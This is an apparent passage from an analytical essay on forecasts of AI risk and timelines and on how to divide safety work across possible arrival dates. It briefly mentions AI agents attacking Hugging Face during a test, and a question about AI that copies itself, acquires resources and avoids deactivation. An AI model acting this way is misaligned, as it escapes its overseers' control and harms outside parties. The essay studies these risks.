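"Existential catastrophe" here meant human extinction, or a collapse that left, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. It did not include a future in which humanity prospered but had permanently lost control to AI. We can therefore infer very little from the 0.12% about how likely the sceptics thought a gradual loss of control was.

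In the same study, both groups also forecast a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, whether deliberately, by accident or through human misuse; a halving of the human population; and a fall in human well-being below 4 out of 10. The groups were much closer on this question, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance that at least one of these would happen and the concerned group giving 40%. The sceptics' 30% covers more than extinction, and much of it could come from people using AI to make other people miserable.

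| Chance of at least one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to nearly 40% because each is a separate median.)

Much of the fall in the ratio between the two groups' estimates comes from broadening the definition of disaster, so it doesn't follow that they expect the same disaster at different speeds. For 2100, the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' on the narrow definition, but less than five times as high on the broad one. Extending the period to a thousand years reduced the ratio to 1.3. In percentage points, however, the gap grew from 20 to 27 when the definition widened, and it shrank to 10 only when the period lengthened.

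The two groups also disagreed about which danger was more likely. The concerned group put the chance of AI deliberately causing human extinction by 2100 at 12%, while the sceptics put it at 0.02%. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure.

The sceptics put the risk at 12% in the 22nd century and an average of about 2.5% a century after that. This is closer to a long dangerous period followed by a safer one than to the concerned group's single dangerous period, which is mostly over by 2100. In Thorstad's model, a long dangerous period lowers the value of getting through this century safely, so although the two groups' totals are similar, they don't have equally strong reasons to act now.

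### How much of the disagreement is about pace?

Both groups expected "powerful AI" by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 800, even though they thought such AI would probably arrive within the lifetimes of people already born.

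Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

The sceptics had several reasons to expect such a long delay. The remaining 5% of tasks might be important ones that only people could do, much as difficult road conditions had held back self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and AI would need physical power to run the world. Societies might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned.

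So the pace of takeoff and diffusion matters more than the arrival date. The 2045 and 2450 answers can't isolate the effect of that pace, because people who expect AI to stay obedient will also expect humans to stay in charge for longer. Rosenberg and colleagues list timelines as one of four main sources of disagreement, along with how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

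One of the study's hypothetical questions shows the difference over goals. Participants imagined that by 2030 a panel of experts chosen by the concerned group had agreed on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. The median concerned participant's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would then fall from 25% to 2%. The sceptics' estimate would not change, because they had never thought that badly aligned goals were likely to cause extinction.

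People also disagreed about whether faster progress raises or lowers the risk. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%, and every sceptic's estimate was below the lowest concerned estimate. Across both groups, ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower the risk and four thought it would make no difference. The eight included six of the eleven concerned participants. One argument for lower risk was that an economy can grow that fast only if people have learned to control very capable AI.

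Some evidence does suggest that sceptics would see less risk if progress slowed. If corporate investment in AI fell by three quarters from its 2021 level by 2030, the median sceptic would halve their estimate of catastrophe by 2100, from 0.1% to 0.05%. A six-month international pause would lower it only to 0.09%. Part of the reduction arises because the estimates stop at 2100, and a delayed catastrophe can fall after that date. One sceptic remarked that the answer would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later.

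The sceptics were more open to evidence than to theory. The question expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. The median sceptic thought this was 1% likely, and would raise their estimated chance of catastrophe to about 1% if it happened. The concerned group thought it was 25% likely. But learning the answer would remove, on average, only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair from the two groups. Near-term economic growth and many common measures of AI ability would narrow the gap even less.

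July's break-in at Hugging Face involved some of the behaviour in that question, but it was not an evaluator's finding that AI had all three abilities. People who said they were waiting for real-world demonstrations should still give it some weight. They also said society would respond well to early signs of danger, and the response to the break-in is a test of that claim.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the thought that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often wiped out less intelligent ones. The same general outlook may therefore lead people both to expect slow progress and to doubt extinction, in which case the expectation isn't the reason for the doubt. Nobody can tell which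 explanation is right from a study of 22 people, whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly.

More recent evidence also suggests that a group can expect AGI sooner and still be more optimistic about AI's effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did, whereas in 2022 they had expected it later. The two groups gave almost the same chances that AI would matter as much as electricity or agriculture by 2040. Yet 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, against 57.5% of the experts. These were different experts from those surveyed in 2022, and someone can expect a positive effect while seeing a small chance of disaster.

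*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers the chance effectively zero even though he expects machines to match human intelligence eventually.

### Slow diffusion and a tougher society

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to have large effects. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and organisations to use those products well, and they expect the last stage to take decades. After Edison's first central power station opened, factories took nearly forty years to get much benefit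 from electricity, partly because they had to rearrange their buildings and their work around it.

Safety concerns also slow the spread of AI. A hospital cannot try thousands of treatments on its patients to see what works. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases in practice and gave doctors too many false alarms. They expect organisations to keep people in charge of important decisions because unreliable systems are bad for business and regulators will require it.

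Expecting slow progress also makes people doubt the power-seeking argument. A system that took its instructions literally enough to cause a disaster would fail at many small tasks before anyone trusted it with a big one. They therefore treat catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and worry more about accidents, misuse, inequality, the concentration of power and damage to democracy.

People who expect slow progress still want governments to act now by building *resilience*, the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever its source. Against phishing emails, for instance, better mail filters are more promising than trying to train a model never to write one, since nothing in an innocent-looking email shows whether it is part of a fraud. They also oppose keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted organisations, because a mistake or abuse by one of them would then affect everyone.

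Resilience is a good choice for someone unsure about pace, since working mail filters and honest elections are useful in any future. It is weakest against risks that start inside an AI company. Hospitals and banks may take decades to adopt a new system, but its developer can use it the same day because it doesn't have to reassure customers first. Slow diffusion protects people from a system only if the system stays contained. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had deployed them.

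Narayanan and Kapoor have since partly changed their position. With Rishi Bommasani, an AI policy researcher, they argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. They want to reform institutions to cope with those effects, and consider resilience the most neglected defence. Someone can therefore accept most of the recent evidence on AI's abilities and still make the argument from slow diffusion.

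### No explosion, but a moratorium

Toby Ord has a somewhat similar doubt but draws a much more drastic conclusion. In July 2026 he told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that self-improving AI will probably not set off an intelligence explosion. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, roughly a decade earlier than the medians of the institute's panel, although the definitions differ. Someone can therefore doubt an explosion without expecting transformative AI to arrive late.

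Ord expects a further delay after that. He compares a new AI system of extraordinary intelligence to the brightest student ever to leave university, whom a company would still hesitate to make chief executive. The system would lack relationships, trust and knowledge of how that company works, and some of this takes years to acquire because the relevant events haven't happened yet. He estimates that it might take anywhere from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

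He still can't rule out transformative AI within nine months, and thinks that even a temporary acceleration could be dangerous. He compares governments to a town near a volcano. Some experts think it may erupt within a year, and others expect it to take ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan for the first case and earthworks to divert the lava for the second. The town would be making a mistake if it treated the experts' disagreement as a reason to pick the more convenient date.

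Ord's main proposal is a moratorium on building superintelligence. He prefers this to a pause, which implies that work will restart automatically. Under a moratorium, society would need a compelling reason to lift the ban. He thinks America and China could eventually agree to one, and gradual progress is central to his argument. If AI improves step by step, both governments will see increasingly dangerous systems, which will make the threat concrete.

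The obvious difficulty is checking that the other side complies. Ord replies that people tend to declare verification impossible after less than a day's thought. During the Cold War, America and the Soviet Union needed to prove that they were getting rid of nuclear bombers. Somebody eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Rival governments might similarly destroy equal amounts of computing hardware, inspect each other's data centres, or use chips that report their location.

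Ord also puts more faith in moral norms than most people who write about AI. Around 1900, many intellectuals assumed that once humans could alter the makeup of future generations, everyone would do it. People gained some of that ability and mostly decided that using it would be wrong. Ord would like researchers to feel the same way about building AI whose reasoning people can't read. The comparison is appealing, but AI developers would have to give up much more, because a successful AI company could be worth a trillion dollars and human cloning never offered profits on that scale.

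Ord acknowledges that a moratorium could also go wrong if computing power piled up while it lasted, or if many companies waited just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. He suggests restricting the few firms that make crucial chipmaking equipment. Such big plans take many years, so slower progress strengthens the case for some work. He points out that starting a European alternative to the American companies would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but might be the most important thing to do if it were ten years away.

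### Late arrival and full speed ahead

Ege Erdil, formerly a researcher at Epoch AI, expects advanced AI to arrive late and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argued that AI able to do all remote work was probably about two decades away. He thought AI still lacked many abilities that people take for granted and would need far more computing power to acquire them. He also doubted that automating AI research would cause a sudden explosion in progress, because research requires experiments and hardware as well as ideas.

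Erdil still expects the world to change greatly. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu predicted that the economy would eventually double every year or two. They also rejected the usual framing of AI alignment. That month they and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), the three argue that full automation is inevitable, and that people can only choose whether to hasten it or leave that to others.

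Erdil's late dates do little to support this conclusion. Twenty years would be a good length of time to negotiate the treaties Ord wants or build the institutions Narayanan and Kapoor want. Erdil is less interested in them because he doubts the alignment argument and people's ability to steer technology very far. Someone who shared his dates but accepted Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build, would have a strong reason to use the twenty years to prepare.

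The argument from inevitability is also weaker than it sounds. Full automation could be certain to arrive while its safety, its date and who controls it remain open. Similarly, even if somebody was bound to invent nuclear weapons, countries did not have to build more than 60,000 of them or later dismantle most of them.

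## How to divide effort when the pace is unknown

Most people can't tell whether Erdil, Ord or the AI Futures Project has the right dates, and they have to choose what to work on anyway. They can weight the leverage of their work at each possible date by that date's probability, as in the earlier example with three dates. With only two dates, this is

value of the work = *p*(early) × leverage(early) + *p*(late) × leverage(late)

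Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2030. They could spend the next year testing AI models, which would do five units of good if AI arrives early and one if it arrives late. Or they could teach students, which would do nothing in the early case and three units of good in the late one. Testing is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 units on average and teaching is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so they should teach. If the chance of early arrival is 40%, testing is worth 2.6 and teaching 1.8. The better choice switches at about 29%, so a modest change in the forecast could change what this person should do. The forecast would matter much less to someone who was far better at testing than at teaching.

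### What a future without an AI takeover is worth

People usually think of leverage as how far someone can lower the risk. In January 2026, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, argued that this leaves something out. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. They distinguish two ways of doing good:

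takeover impact = fall in the chance of an AI takeover × value of a future without one

trajectory impact = rise in the value of a future without a takeover × chance of avoiding one

Research on controlling AI mostly has takeover impact. Stopping a few people from using obedient AI to stage a coup has trajectory impact.

Taylor and MacAskill consider three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds this AI, while most governments and industries have hardly begun to use AI. If it happens in 2035, people will have had years to get used to AI at roughly today's level, but China may be in the lead. If it happens in 2045, China and America are about equally likely to be ahead. Takeoff is probably slower in the later scenarios, partly because whatever had made AI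 hard to improve until then would still make it hard afterwards.

To value a future without an AI takeover, they estimate the chance that it turns out nearly as well as it could. They multiply four probabilities, each conditional on everything above it in the table having gone well.

| Chance that | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
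| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They avoid big mistakes in developing and combining those values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

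Taylor's 76% in the top row shows how the reasoning works. For 2027, Taylor gives America an 85% chance of a decisive advantage over every other country, and a 22% chance that a handful of people then seize control. China has a 10% chance of the advantage, with a 50% chance that a handful of people end up in control. The total risk is

0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 23.7%

By 2035 the risk of an American coup falls to 10%, because people are better prepared, but China's chance of having the advantage rises to 30%. The total risk is 20.5%, only slightly better. By 2045 the Chinese part of the risk alone is 25%.

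Dividing the 2035 product by the 2027 product gives 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29 for Taylor and 0.068 ÷ 0.044 = 1.54 for MacAskill. A future without a takeover is therefore worth 29% or 54% more if AI arrives in 2035. (Without rounding, the figures are 31% and 56%. For 2045, Forethought prints products of 0.14 and 0.043, but the estimates multiply to 0.16 and 0.042.)

Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. The same effort should easily achieve the larger reduction if an hour of work has two to four times as much effect with three years left as with ten, as in the earlier example of diminishing returns.

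The numbers are very uncertain. Taylor calls the estimates in three of the four rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about the last row. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the best date. Both initially thought a later date was probably better, and changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much China's growing chance of leading would matter. They consider the method more important than the results.

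Taylor and MacAskill also agree much more about dates than about how good the future will be. MacAskill's products are only about a quarter of Taylor's, which hardly affects the choice between 2027 and 2035 but matters a great deal for the choice of task. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80%, raising the value of the future by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. Lowering takeover risk by one point in the 2035 scenario is worth 0.0027 on Taylor's figures and 0.0007 on MacAskill's. Improving the future is worth about three times as much per point on Taylor's figures and twelve times as much on MacAskill's, though nobody knows how hard it is to achieve a point of either kind.

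Taylor and MacAskill advise people who know the field well and can start work on preventing a takeover immediately to focus on the early scenario, in which there would be plenty of money but little time to train anyone new. They advise funders to aim closer to 2035, because new projects would struggle to make good use of tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. A slower takeoff might also let funders pay for large numbers of AI systems that can do research at a human level, which is much easier than hiring and training people.

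For work that improves a future without a takeover, they tentatively suggest aiming at 2045, since people are more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives late. If the chance of avoiding one were 60% in the early scenario and 90% in the late one, the same improvement would be worth 50% more in the late one. But they admit that today's AI safety community will probably have less influence over the countries and companies that matter by then, and someone aiming at 2045 also has to guess which ones those will be.

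### Hedging against an early date

The Forethought estimates don't include how likely each date is. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that people should spread their probability over a very wide range of dates. His median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that the date is between 3 and 100 years away.

He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and that most of them are very unsure themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario, was a good example at the time. His most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was 2028 and his median was 2030, but he also gave a 10% chance to dates beyond 2050. By American presidential term, he gave 28% to the current one, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later ones. By his estimates, a government that planned only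 for the next term, the most likely one, would probably have planned for the wrong term.

Since March the evidence has moved towards earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters had been among the furthest behind, and that experts and he himself had also predicted progress that was too slow. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and only by a little. This is a good reason to move the whole range of dates earlier, but not to narrow it, since everyone could have been wrong for the same reason and the next surprise could be a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence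 that year as the baseline.

Ord recommends *hedging*, which means putting somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared then. He wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone further and are *betting* on early arrival, though he admits it is hard to know how they divide their time.

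If people working on AI risk are betting on fast progress, they probably neglect work that takes years to pay off. Ord's examples include founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, foundational research, a PhD, a major career change, rising through a government department, and training students. Most of these achieve less than quicker options over three years, but they can achieve much more over ten.

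Writing a book is another example. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have much effect, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, and then wait for it to come out and be read. Ord gives AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. If the alternative is a project that has its effect immediately, the book has to be 1.25 times as good to be worth writing. It would have to be twice as good if the chance were 50%, and four times as good if it were 75%.

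Ord accepts that early work may also get a bonus for being neglected, which can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. If the quick project does three times as much good in the early case, the book has to be 1.75 times as good to match it, even if the early case has only a one in five chance. But people's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it is still their best about half the time after they allow for AI.

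A late arrival also changes which plans make sense. By 2035 other companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept from AI companies. Ord therefore suggests being more open to plans that could not work today and less willing to compromise one's values to please whoever is in charge now. He also advises against claims that will discredit everyone worried about AI if nothing dramatic happens for years. People who publicise 2027 as the year of superintelligence run that risk, even if they privately think it only 40% likely.

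### Short-timeline work first, and the rest later

A simple rule seems to avoid most of this calculation, which is to do the work that helps if AI arrives soon and leave everything else until later. People will have time to catch up if AI arrives late, but they won't get a second chance if it arrives early. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that switching from short plans to long ones is easier than the reverse. Work aimed at an early date also tends to keep some of its value, since researchers who spend two years testing today's models will have useful skills for testing later ones.

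The rule works well for research that gets easier as dangerous systems get closer, but badly for recruiting and treaties, where people can't make up lost years.

Another problem is that the rule may postpone long projects indefinitely. Suppose the chance that AI arrives within five years stays at one in five however much time passes. Someone following the rule would then make the same choice every year. There is a 64% chance that AI will still not have arrived after ten years, and in that case they would not have started a single five-year project. One way to avoid this is to set a date in advance, for example by deciding to put half of one's effort into slower work if people are still doing most AI research in 2029.

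The rule also assumes that long-term research is useless unless people finish it in time. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that AI systems could finish it instead. People might need decades to develop a mathematical theory of how AI agents make decisions, but if they work out the right questions before AI can do research, AI could do the rest. Without that preparation, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about what to study.

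That depends on the AI being trustworthy and on somebody asking it to do the work. One commenter points out that AI companies might give their computing power to other projects, so an obscure theory that their leaders don't respect might never be developed. Another guesses that long-term research would still be about ten times less useful if AI arrived early. Both objections seem reasonable, and they suggest that someone with an unfinished theory should concentrate on stating the problem clearly and finding a way to check proposed solutions, because an AI system could produce many wrong answers very quickly.

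Some work that helps if advanced AI comes early does harm if it comes late. For example, campaigners lose credibility if they warn of a particular date and it passes without incident. Mowshowitz gives a better rule than "short-timeline work first". He thinks a plan is bad if it would take too long to help if the crucial events happen in 2027, and also if it requires them to happen then and has no fallback. Hardly any individual project passes both tests, but a group of people can pass them by working on different projects.

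### Students, senior researchers, funders and governments

Delaney thinks people should perhaps aim at their 30th-percentile date, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. But two people with the same forecast can have good reasons to aim at different dates. A senior employee of an AI company can influence decisions next month, while a schoolchild can't do much before 2030.

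In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Trevor Levin, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, compares taking an entry-level policy job immediately with doing a master's in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. He assumes the degree makes the graduate 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036 and makes no difference afterwards. He weights each period by its share of the important decisions about AI: 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% after that. Through 2036, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree narrowly wins.

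Levin then assumes that work before 2029 has three times the leverage of work between 2029 and 2036. The job now scores 45 + 45 = 90 and the degree still scores 63. The student would have to become twice as effective for the degree to break even. Levin took the multiplier of three from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and says it could be totally wrong, but any multiplier above 1.2 favours the job.

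The weaker assumption is that a new employee does as much good in each of the first two years as in later ones. If each of those years is worth less than 40% of a later one, the degree is again the better choice. A student with an offer from an organisation that tests AI models should probably take it, but one who would spend 2027 on routine office administration should probably study. Either a job or a degree can provide the expertise that 80,000 Hours wants people to start building, and some universities let students pause a degree if something urgent comes up.

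Senior researchers have the least reason to wait, because they don't need training and few other people could do their work if advanced AI arrived early. Jurkovic (2026) gives the most urgent version of this argument in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, written a week after METR's report on Anthropic. He argues that avoiding catastrophe may require slowing or pausing AI development within 6 to 12 months. He wants outside researchers to investigate incidents and measure how far AI has automated AI research, and he wants company researchers to give them access. He recommends that people without technical skills press AI companies or the Californian government for a pause.

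Measuring AI progress looks like a good choice even for a researcher who doubts Jurkovic's dates, because the methods and the working relationships with companies would still be useful in 2035. A campaign for a pause in 2027 is riskier, since it could produce little of lasting use if it failed. A researcher with a slower research programme that nobody else understands should at least write it up, and could spend a day a week teaching it to someone younger.

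Funders can prepare for several possible arrival dates for advanced AI at once. Suppose a foundation has $100 million, but good projects that prepare for early arrival can use only $30 million. It should spend that $30 million soon and put most of the rest into slower work, even if early arrival is likely, because more money for the early projects would achieve little. Forethought's examples of slower work include building an AI safety field in China, supporting politicians at the start of their careers, and reaching students.

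Some funders own shares in AI companies, which will probably be worth most if AI arrives soon, when the money will be hardest to spend well. If AI arrives late, today's leading companies may have crashed or fallen behind long before the slower projects need funding. Selling some of the shares now would protect the funding for those projects.

Governments have enough staff to prepare for advanced AI arriving early or late, so they have little excuse for planning for only one date. Ord also warns them against waiting until the experts agree. The uncertainty will probably last until the events are happening, and by then only blunt, hasty measures will be available. For an early arrival, a government needs legal powers to inspect or stop a dangerous project, and people who know how to use them. For a late one, it needs treaties and institutions that still work when other companies and countries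 are in the lead, so its laws should apply to what AI systems can do rather than to a list of today's developers.

Much of the preparation for an early arrival takes little effort. A legislature that drafts emergency powers in 2027 and never needs them has wasted a few months of lawyers' time, but one that waits until everyone agrees there is an emergency may not finish the law in time to use it.
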